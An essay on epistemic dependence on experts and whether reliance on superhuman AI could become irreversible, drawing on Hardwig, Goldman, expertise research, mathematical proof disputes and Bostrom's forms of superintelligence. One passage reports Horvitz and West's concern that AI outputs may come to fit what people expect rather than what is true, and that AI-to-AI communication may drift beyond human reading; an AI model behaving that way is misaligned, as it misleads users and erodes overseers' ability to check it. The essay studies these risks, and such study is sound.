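# Human expertise gaps and AI capability gaps: could dependence on superhuman AI become one-way?

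## What does it mean to depend on an expert?

Epistemic dependence means believing something, or acting on it, because someone else has the reasons for it, without having those reasons oneself. A patient who agrees to a heart operation on a surgeon's advice depends on the surgeon in this way. The surgeon has read the scans, knows the studies that compare surgery with drugs, and has seen how earlier patients fared. The patient lacks this knowledge. People rely on mechanics, engineers and lawyers in the same way, and every expert is a layperson in most fields. People now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and some AI systems outperform the best humans at particular tasks. Relying on such a system may be one more case of trusting an expert, or it could become a dependence that people can no longer end.

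Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes the human case as one in which a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B's reasons concern A; a patient's reasons for trusting a surgeon, for example, might be the surgeon's training or a family doctor's referral. Hardwig argues that such reasons are not evidence for p. When a patient learns that the surgeon has good medical reasons to operate, those reasons get no stronger. If each person in a chain relies on the next, the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, or the belief has no basis.

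Hardwig describes a layperson who has not done the expert's inquiry, may lack the talent ever to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. He believes relativity physics, for example, but after a losing struggle with freshman calculus he suspects that no amount of effort would give him the evidence for it. He still calls this belief rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. He also thinks that a layperson should usually defer to the expert. A patient may raise a good objection to a surgeon's plan, but only someone with the surgeon's training can tell whether it is good.

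### Learning, explaining and checking

This dependence is limited because the patient, or someone like the patient, could learn what the surgeon knows, the surgeon could explain it, and another trained person could check it.

Whether learning could end the dependence depends largely on who counts as "someone like the patient". A given patient may be too old, too busy or too bad at anatomy to become a surgeon, but medical schools keep turning laypeople into surgeons. How far training can take an ordinary person is an empirical question. Hardwig allows that a talented enough person could perhaps stop relying on any given expert. Nobody could stop relying on all of them, because each person believes far more than they could investigate in a lifetime. So an individual can end only a few dependences, while a society can train people to end any particular one.

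An expert's explanation may not help a layperson judge whether the expert is right. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Seger's dissertation comparing trust in human experts with trust in AI, describes a physician who sets out a cancer treatment and explains the choice of drugs, doses and timings. A patient without medical training is unlikely to recognize that those details support the physician's claim. The explanation is still useful because it may show the patient that the plan accepts more pain in exchange for a longer life, which the patient can judge, and it gives a second physician reasoning to check.

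People can check an expert's claim directly or indirectly. A direct check examines the reasons for the claim or its result, as a second surgeon does when reading the same scans. An indirect check judges the claim by its source, looking at the surgeon's record, credentials and interests, and at whether colleagues agree. Patients mostly make indirect checks, but they can make some direct ones, such as noticing whether they climb stairs more easily a few months after the operation.

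Indirect checks on an expert work because somebody else has made direct ones. A patient can learn something from a surgeon's qualification because examiners once looked at the surgeon's work. Hardwig makes a related point about a patient who asks their doctor which local cardiologist is good. The patient then has reasons to believe that the doctor has reasons to believe that the cardiologist has reasons to believe a given claim. This extends and refines the patient's reliance on experts but doesn't end it. Hardwig also observes that an expert's bias or bad faith matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the arguments on their merits and will discover a colleague's bias. It seems to follow that if an expert had no peers, everyone would be in the layperson's position and would have to worry about the expert's motives.

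In practice, a large group may do the checking instead of one trained person. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, who measured some 300,000 events and isolated 47 of interest. No one person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was produced. He concludes that either people can know things vicariously or it is the community that knows. Even here, though, some human understands each part of the work.

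### Five grounds for choosing between experts

Laypeople often have to act before anyone can teach them the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson can reasonably rely on when two experts disagree. He grants that the layperson could in principle become an expert too, but sets that possibility aside and lists five possible sources of evidence.

A layperson can first compare the experts' arguments. Someone who cannot judge the technical premises may still notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other offers no rebuttals. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that it is a delicate one because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

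Agreement from other experts is a second source, and Goldman shows with some probability theory that counting heads can mislead. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the disputed claim, X the event that the first expert believes H, and Y the event that a second expert believes it too. How far the two opinions together should move a listener toward H depends on this ratio:

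[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first expert alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. Suppose each expert believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The first expert then contributes a factor of 4. If the second forms an opinion independently, that adds another factor of 4, for a total of 16. If the second always copies the first, whether or not H is true, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and the total stays at 4 however many such followers join in. Someone who goes along with the first expert 40% of the time, equally often when H is true and when it is false, also adds nothing. The second expert's agreement counts as further evidence for H only if they are more likely to go along with the first when H is true than when it is false.

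Goldman's third source is other experts' appraisal of the expert, including formal credentials such as an academic degree. His fourth is evidence about the expert's interests and biases. He cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

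The fifth source, which Goldman thinks may be the best, is the expert's track record. He argues that laypeople can use it, even though checking past answers seems to require the expertise in question, because a claim they cannot check at one time may be one they can check at another. Ordinary people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were thousands of possible wrong answers, is very unlikely to be guessing.

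Goldman presents this partly as a reply to Hardwig, whom he reads as making the layperson's trust "blind". Their views are closer than that suggests, because Hardwig's formula already credits the layperson with reasons for trusting the expert. Goldman adds an account of how someone could get such reasons from scratch, by seeing a prediction come true or a repair succeed. Some claims, however, never produce a result that a layperson can recognize. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and notes that a juror, for example, has no chance to collect the witnesses' track records.

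### The argument about AI

Seger uses the relation between novice and expert as a model for the relation between user and AI system. Both relations are "epistemically imbalanced", meaning that one side can draw conclusions that the other could not reach, reproduce or, in some cases, understand alone. If the model fits, much of what Goldman says about human experts should also apply to AI systems, though whether a machine counts as an expert is a separate question. The following sections examine the argument that the model stops fitting beyond a certain point.

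A capability gap is the difference between what two minds, or a person and a system, can do in a given field. Cognitive architecture is the basic make-up of a mind: its memory, speed, senses and ways of learning. A superhuman system is an AI that outperforms the best humans at a given task, even one as narrow as chess. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field.

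Dependence is one-way when the dependent party can no longer end it without unbearable losses. It is temporary when the party could still do so, even if it never does. A patient may rely on surgeons for life, but the patient's society can train another surgeon to replace or correct the first, so for society the dependence is temporary. Because a society can end dependences on human experts that an individual cannot, for AI the party that matters most is people in general.

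The argument then runs as follows.

1. The gap between a human expert and a layperson has a limit, because both have the same cognitive architecture.
2. The gap between an AI system and people may have no such limit, or one that lies very much further out.
3. Beyond some width of gap, people can neither learn what the system knows nor check its answers.
4. If the gap widens faster than people learn, it will pass that width, and people will then be unable to end their dependence.

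The claim that expertise gaps between humans have a limit is mainly empirical, and research on error gives it a little support. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, interprets the evidence as showing that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. We would expect this if training adds knowledge to a mind without changing its basic make-up. A drawback of this shared make-up is that a second surgeon may make the same mistake as the first.

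Whether AI gaps have a limit is also an empirical question, but it rests on a disputed picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They prefer to see it as a technology broadly like electricity or the internet, both of which they consider significant. On this view, comparing two kinds of mind is a poor place to start.

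The claim that people can no longer learn or check once the gap is wide enough is partly conceptual. People can sometimes check a claim without learning the reasoning behind it, as when the passer-by in Santa Fe confirms the eclipse without knowing how anyone predicted it. What it would mean for a mind to be unable to grasp an idea is a philosophical question, but we need experiments to find where actual people stop being able to learn or check.

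The final step relies on an empirical claim about the relative speeds of AI progress and human learning, and on a conceptual inference from that claim. The inference is incomplete in two ways. First, a gap can keep widening without ever passing a given width. For example, if it grows by half a unit in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, its total growth never reaches one unit. Second, people who can neither learn from a system nor check it might still switch it off and do without it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that doing without the system would cause more harm than people could bear.

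In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, raised a version of this worry in a *Science* editorial, "A narrowing window to understand AI". They warn in the abstract that the window may "close beyond recovery". *AI's Understanding of Humans Has Begun to Exceed Humans' Understanding of AI* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the three trends that concern them. First, AI systems increasingly design and optimize other AI systems, in mathematical spaces where human intuition fails. Second, AI systems interact with each other in large numbers, and their communication may drift away from human language and reasoning. Third, adaptive AI agents are learning about human behavior so fast that they may come to model people better than people understand the agents. TechRadar's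 *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* lists fear, uncertainty and the need for belonging among the things such systems can model.

Two years earlier, Horvitz (2024) made a milder observation in *A Moment in Time for AI*. He wrote that the capabilities of neural networks (the kind of program behind most current AI) were emerging faster than scientists' understanding of the underlying principles, and he treated this largely as a reason to do more research.

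Much of the 2026 editorial is about how AI systems work rather than what they know. Patients lose little by not knowing how a surgeon's brain works, because other surgeons can inspect the work. The trend toward AI that models people bears more directly on the checks that laypeople use. In Liu's account, Horvitz and West fear that AI outputs will increasingly fit what people expect at the expense of what is true, and that people will gradually lose the habit of doubting and examining them. If so, arguing convincingly would be an even weaker sign of expertise than Goldman thought. Horvitz and West think people can still keep AI within their understanding, but that monitoring its behavior will not be enough. They say people must also watch how it reshapes their own goals and judgment, and stay willing and able to question, audit and steer it.

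## How far can a human expert be ahead of a layperson?

The argument's first premise is that the gap between an expert and a layperson has a limit, because both have the same cognitive architecture. Psychologists have measured parts of that architecture and report tight limits for everyone, including top experts.

### What experts and laypeople share

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about. Psychologists measure it in chunks, meaning groups of items that the person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk for most Americans, but three for someone who has never heard of the FBI. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven chunks. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) treats that number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and reviews a wide range of experiments suggesting that the limit is three to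 five. Chunks can be large. Young adults can recall only three or four idioms or short sentences at a time, but these may add up to twenty words.

People are also slow when they have to act on information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister surveyed many kinds of human behavior and found rates of around 10 bits a second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Pressing the keys harder doesn't raise the rate, because it doesn't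 change the text. Zheng and Meister's estimates for champions are not much higher, at about 12 bits a second for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and about 18 for memorizing a deck of cards.

This figure doesn't cap learning, because the eyes take in vastly more than 10 bits a second and people can learn from what they see without acting on it. But it suggests that experts' lead doesn't come from thinking many times faster than other people.

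Experts also live about as long as laypeople, so an expert can be twenty or thirty years of study ahead of a layperson, but not two hundred. In the United States, a neurosurgeon typically spends four years in medical school and seven in residency after a first degree, and so starts practicing independently in their thirties, with perhaps three decades of work left.

### What training changes

If experts have much the same memory and speed as everyone else, training must change something else. The classic evidence on what it changes comes from Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the club player 8 and the beginner 4.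 When the pieces were scattered at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master's advantage disappeared. The experiment was tiny, with only one master. Gobet and Simon later pooled similar studies and found that strong players keep a small edge on random boards, possibly because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognized familiar groups of pieces and stored each group as one chunk, since a generally better memory would have helped on both kinds of board. They estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, roughly as many as the words a good reader knows. Learning that many in ten years means learning about 14 a day, which is a lot of work but doesn't require an unusual kind of brain.

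*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes how a college student developed this kind of expertise from scratch. At first he could repeat back about seven digits read aloud at one per second. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner, and he coded groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups, which he could retrieve in order from long-term memory. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six, so his working memory had apparently not grown.

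The three researchers suggested that, with a good enough system, there is seemingly no limit to how far practice can improve memory. This seems to challenge the premise, because a shared architecture alone may not limit the gap. But the student needed on average about three hours of practice for each extra digit, and people live for a limited number of hours, so architecture and lifespan together limit the gap.

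On this account, an expert has the same basic mental abilities as other people plus a large store of learned patterns, so someone else should be able to build up the same store. Chase and Ericsson tested this by teaching the student's method to a second runner, who eventually recalled more than 100 digits. Like most learners, the second runner had the advantage of not having to invent the method. Students now learn in one year, for example, the calculus that took mathematicians generations to work out.

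### Who could learn it?

These experiments don't show that Hardwig was wrong to doubt that he could ever master relativity. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked chess players in Argentina how much they had practiced. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, but the fastest needed only about 3,000 and the slowest more than 23,000. Some players had practiced for over 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The players estimated their hours from memory, so the individual figures are rough, but poor recall is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

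The claim that "a layperson could learn it" is therefore often true only of some laypeople. That is enough for a society, but it doesn't help those who can't.

Experts also cannot put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit knowledge, and riding a bicycle is the usual example. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none got one to work from the published articles alone, and that those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one. So an expert's written explanation can fail even when the reader is another physicist, but the knowledge can still be passed on if the two work together.

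Collins also asked how much a person can learn about a field through talk alone. Grygieńć, in *A Layperson Goes to See an Expert…*, a Polish article on democracy and expertise, traces part of Collins's answer to Madeleine J., a sixty-year-old patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had almost no use of her hands, and could not read Braille, so nearly everything she knew of the world came from what other people told her or read to her. Yet Sacks found her eloquent and well informed. Collins himself spent close to thirty years interviewing and observing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. When he and specialists then answered technical questions about the field, a panel of other experts could not tell which answers were his. Collins and Evans named this ability to discuss a field fluently without practicing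 it "interactional expertise".

Grygieńć reports that many critics think this result proves less than it seems to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody can explain a complex activity such as surgery to a person who doesn't share an understanding of the situation, and that this understanding has to come from common experience. Ribeiro and Lima distinguish what people learn from talk alone from what they learn by also watching practitioners work. Thirty years of interviewing surgeons probably wouldn't qualify Collins to operate, but it might let him follow an argument between two surgeons and notice that one had dodged a question, which most patients couldn't do. The critics' point is also consistent with the premise, because even if shared experience is necessary, another human can usually get it by joining the laboratory or the operating theater.

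### The burden of knowledge

Human knowledge keeps growing, but human lives have not lengthened to match. The economist Benjamin Jones works out the consequences in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Innovators must usually learn what earlier people found before they can add something new, so each generation has more to learn. They can train for longer or learn a narrower field, but those who narrow their field need colleagues who know the rest.

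Jones found all of these changes in US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. If the rise in age continued for a century, an inventor who would have got a first patent at 30 would get it at 36, which would shorten a career noticeably but leave most of it.

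When Jones compared fields, he found more specialization and larger teams in those with a deeper stock of knowledge, but the age at first invention hardly varied. People seem willing to accept only so much training before they start work, and they seem to handle the remaining knowledge by specializing. Patents are an imperfect measure, since cheaper travel and communication might also make teams larger. Still, Hardwig's example of a particle physics article with 99 authors fits the same pattern.

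A specialist today may have no greater total lead over a layperson than a specialist had a century ago, because both had one career in which to learn and today's specialist spends it on a smaller area. But the gap between what any one person knows and what people know collectively has grown. Grygieńć sees the growing asymmetry between laypeople and experts as an inevitable result of scientific specialization, and complains that theorists of liberal democracy either deny it or dismiss it as irrelevant to what citizens can decide. If he is right, citizens face a widening gap even when all the experts are human.

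### A proof that no one had read in full

The classification of finite simple groups is probably the most extreme example of this division of labor. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. For instance, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, and the hard part was proving that none are missing. The list consists of the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

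Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Jiqizhixin's *Dozens of Agents Take On a Giant of Mathematics in 24 Days* (2026) reports that Daniel Gorenstein, a leader of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but that other mathematicians then found missing pieces and closed a crucial gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Huxiu's *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that nobody had ever read the proof from beginning to end.

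One mathematician might just be able to read the whole proof in a career, if they were willing to spend most of it reading other people's work. Reading ten pages every working day, a very fast pace for research mathematics, would take six years, and reading two pages a day would take thirty. Each article was the work of one person or a few, and other specialists could read it.

They could also miss errors. In October 2026 Axiom, an AI mathematics company, announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had rewritten the proof so that a computer could check every step. Most of the errors they found were small, but 34 departures from the published record were "noteworthy". The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a component of the classification. Huxiu traces it to a 1986 proof by Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for one group. That group has only 58,800 elements,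 which is tiny by the standards of the subject, yet the mistake had stood for forty years. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes proving the theorem another way, so the classification survived.

So far this account comes mostly from the company. If it is accurate, the human experts understood their own proof less well than they believed, though they had not lost that understanding. According to Huxiu, the repair drew on a theory that Ronald Solomon published in 1976, and Solomon and Richard Lyons helped work out the repair. Both men have spent much of their careers writing a shorter and more unified version of the proof. The case would be more worrying if everyone with their knowledge had retired without teaching it to anyone.

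### A proof that other experts cannot accept

The abc conjecture raises a different problem, because a single expert claims to understand something that most of his peers say they cannot follow or do not believe. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor. For each sum, r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, much larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, r is 2 × 3 = 6, smaller than c. According to the conjecture, cases like the second are rare. More exactly, for any power k greater than 1, only finitely many of these sums have c greater than r^k.

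In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, posted a proof of about 600 pages on his website. It relied on a framework of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The Phys.org report *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) describes what happened next. Many mathematicians assumed from his reputation that the proof was sound and that they only had to catch up with him. They still did not understand it after workshops in 2015 and 2016, which Mochizuki declined to attend. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with him, and afterwards said that it had a gap. Mochizuki replied that they had created the gap by simplifying his work. A journal of which he is editor in chief then accepted the proof, though its editors said that he took no part in the decision.

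Mathematicians normally take a long time to accept a difficult proof, but the amount of confusion over Mochizuki's proof is unusual. An essay in *Inference* (2019) points out that experts can usually recognize important new ideas long before they have checked the details. Number theorists knew that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was groundbreaking even though it turned out to contain an error, but they could not agree on whether Mochizuki's was groundbreaking.

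They still had not agreed by 2026. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory faulty, and that hardly any expert will still comment. Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining believers as "a small circle of die-hards" in Kyoto and Nottingham. Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete but that Joshi's own papers supply a robust version of the theory. Mochizuki devotes much of his reply, *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), to what he regards as mathematical misunderstandings.

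The most careful recent assessment comes from Project LANA, a group in Japan that began preparing in 2023 to put the theory into a form that a computer can check. According to the group's interim report, summarized in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12, in the third of Mochizuki's papers, follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, they found no clear explanation of why two ways of calculating a certain volume have to be equivalent. The group suspended judgment on whether this is a gap in the proof or a sign that its members do not yet understand the theory deeply enough. Mochizuki is also working on a computer-checkable version, which he presents in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) partly as a tool for communication.

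It would be a stretch to conclude from the dispute over Mochizuki's proof that one human has reached an idea no other human could learn. If the proof is wrong, he isn't ahead of his peers on this point, and the dispute isn't evidence of how far ahead a person can get. If it is right, he may be ahead of nearly all of them, but his close colleagues, some of whom are helping to write the computer version, have presumably learned the theory from him.

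The case counts more against the idea that another trained person can always check an expert's claim. After fourteen years, specialists who have tried hard to follow the proof cannot tell whether they have found an error or failed to understand it. A layperson is even less able to judge. Mochizuki and Scholze both have outstanding records, so comparing their credentials helps little. Goldman's warning about counting the experts on each side also applies, because an outsider can hardly find out whether Mochizuki's colleagues would have agreed with him even if the proof were wrong. Most laypeople would do best to go with the majority and treat the conjecture as unproven, without being certain.

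### In what sense is the gap bounded?

An expert's lead over a layperson in any one field is limited to what one person can learn in a working life. Even so, thirty years of learning can put an expert so far ahead that a layperson cannot follow a single page of their work.

Human cognitive architecture limits the kind of lead an expert can have. Experts build their knowledge with a working memory of about four chunks and a human amount of experience. A layperson can in principle retrace those steps, often in less time because they can skip the dead ends. This is more of an inference than a measured fact. It is well supported for chess and digit spans but less certain for rare talents, since a person of average ability might never complete the steps that mathematicians like Mochizuki or Scholze can.

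The bound therefore holds for a community, not for each of its members, and it also covers knowledge that no individual holds. If a hundred mathematicians could prove the classification, another hundred could learn it, each taking a part. They would need teachers who still know the tacit parts, or time to work them out again. The abc dispute suggests that learning can stall for more than a decade when the person who knows most and the people who want to learn cannot agree on what the problem is.

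## Is there an upper limit to how far AI could be ahead of people?

Working memory and the length of a single career limit human experts, but not computers. Computers can hold more in memory, run faster, and pass on what they have learned by copying files. The argument's second premise is that their lead over people may therefore have no limit, or only a very distant one. How much this matters for human understanding depends partly on what that lead consists of.

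### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Quality superintelligence*.

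Speed alone could produce an enormous lead. A mind that ran 100 times faster than ours would do a century of thinking in a year, and a person could retrace less than five months of its work in a forty-year career. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes more extreme examples from Bostrom, who imagines a detailed computer copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

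A sped-up copy of a human brain could do more thinking than fits in a human lifetime, but its working memory would still hold only about four chunks of information, so a person could follow any single step of its reasoning. People might even keep up by sharing the work, as mathematicians did to classify the finite simple groups. A hundred people could retrace a century of its thought in a year if it divided neatly among them. But a million copies of a mind 100 times faster than ours could do the work of 100 million people, which is more researchers than the world has.

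Those copies would form a collective. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that collectives do best on tasks that divide into parts, and that they lose time to communication. One commenter on the summary claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organization. Others reply that earlier scientists had easier discoveries left to make. The figure depends heavily on which advances count as significant, but under either explanation a million extra minds would produce much less than a million times as much progress. AI copies might lose less than human scientists do, because Bostrom expects some of them could share memories directly.

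Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee would presumably not learn algebra even with a thousand years or a thousand companions. If an AI were ahead of people in this way, more time or more colleagues might not help people understand it either. An AI ahead only in speed or numbers could also be hard to understand in practice, but people could in principle understand it given enough time and colleagues.

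The distinction between speed and quality is not completely firm. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, so a quality superintelligence arguably does what a person could do, only much faster. But people can carry out steps without understanding them, as children do when they get long division right without knowing why it works. Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one, so a lead in speed may become a lead in quality.

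### What "no limit" could mean

People who call the gap "unbounded" may mean that it has no limit, that its limit lies far above human level, or that it will keep growing for as long as it matters.

Taken literally, "no limit at all" is false, because computers are physical objects. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a paper from 2000, works out how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for an elementary logical operation, and this time shrinks as the energy available for the operation grows. A system with average energy E can therefore perform at most this many operations per second:

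2E / πħ

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. If all the energy in the kilogram's mass went into computing, E would equal mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach this limit. Existing computers fall far short of it, partly because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing. The fastest supercomputers weigh hundreds of tonnes and perform roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those counts as ten thousand logical operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform more than 10^28 times as many.

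Building larger machines would only postpone the problem. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* puts an upper bound on the computation that all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* considers a civilization that spreads into space. Because it cannot travel faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth, so computing power cannot grow exponentially forever.

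These limits are so remote that they hardly affect the argument, which only requires any limit to be far above human level. Physics doesn't guarantee that AI will approach them, since more operations don't always bring more ability. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, finds no principled argument that AI will stop improving once it matches the most capable humans, though it says one might exist. The paper also says that many superhuman systems appear to use methods quite different from people's. If so, there is little reason to expect their progress to stall where ours does.

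The argument also doesn't require the gap to grow forever, only until people can no longer learn from the system or check it. That point may be much closer than the limits of physics. Number theorists have been stuck for fourteen years on a proof by another person. But a gap can be huge without causing this problem. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but people can still check a sum by hand.

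### Ceilings set by the task

Some tasks leave AI little or no room to outdo people. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build such ceilings into a simple model of how general ability turns into skill at a particular game. Below some level of general ability, g1, a player is hopeless at the game and small improvements make no difference, as with toddlers at chess. Between g1 and a higher level, g2, skill rises in a straight line. Above g2, skill is flat again, because the player has nothing left to improve. If g is a player's general ability, and E1 and E2 are the lowest and highest levels of skill, the model is:

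- skill = E1, if g is at or below g1
- skill = E1 + α(g − g1), if g is between g1 and g2
- skill = E2, if g is at or above g2

The slope α is how much skill each extra point of general ability adds. If α is 0.5, a player 400 points ahead in general ability is 200 points ahead in the game. If both players are already above g2, the same 400-point advantage gives no lead in the game.

Engels and colleagues tested the model on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 is sure to win, because the opponent can only reach 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player should say 1 and then answer each of the opponent's moves so that the two moves add up to five. Several language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' results followed the predicted curve, with some deviations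 among the weaker models. The researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model's answers they prefer, as a rough measure of general ability. They say the straight middle section of the curve is a simplification. They are mainly interested in how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

The distance between human level and g2 is what matters for people, and it varies from task to task. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates that the highest possible chess rating is about 4000, because he thinks perfect play always leads to a draw. Nobody has proved that it does, and some other estimates are one to three thousand points higher. All of these estimates are well above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882.

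Outside games, chaos can limit how far AI could be ahead of people. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because the error would grow back to its original size in about ten doublings. A further thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days. A superintelligence might forecast the weather far better than meteorologists and still be unable to say whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

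A fast mind would also have to wait for experiments. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a drug trial that follows patients for five years would seem to last 50,000 years. The mind could design better trials and run more of them at once, but it could not make the patients age faster. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an excerpt from the skeptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), predicts that a superintelligence could not produce a perfect fusion power plant by thought alone, so it would run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments to improve its designs. The need for experiments slows the growth of an AI's lead but does not cap it. It may also help people keep up, because they can see the results when the AI does.

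### What a lead in chess is worth

An Elo rating is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts their results. If the stronger player leads by D points, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player who trails by 400 points has an expected score of about 9%. Trailing by 800 points lowers it to about 1%, equivalent to one win or two draws in a hundred games, and trailing by 1,200 lowers it to about 0.1%. The weaker player would hardly notice the change from 800 to 1,200, because they would already be losing nearly every game.

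Top chess programs are clearly better than any human, but nobody knows by exactly how many rating points. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from a top program's does not reliably measure the gap, because people mostly play people and programs mostly play programs, so their ratings come from separate pools. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would widen the apparent gap by 500 points without changing any prediction about games between programs. Regan recalls in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against people, so they had to forecast where the machines would stand on the human scale.

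Skeptics also use chess to argue that superhuman ability is less alien and less powerful than it sounds. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in less than a day in 2017 and then beat the leading program, Stockfish. As the online excerpt notes, AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could see the point of most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. On this view, AlphaZero wins by doing what good human players do, but better and more consistently.

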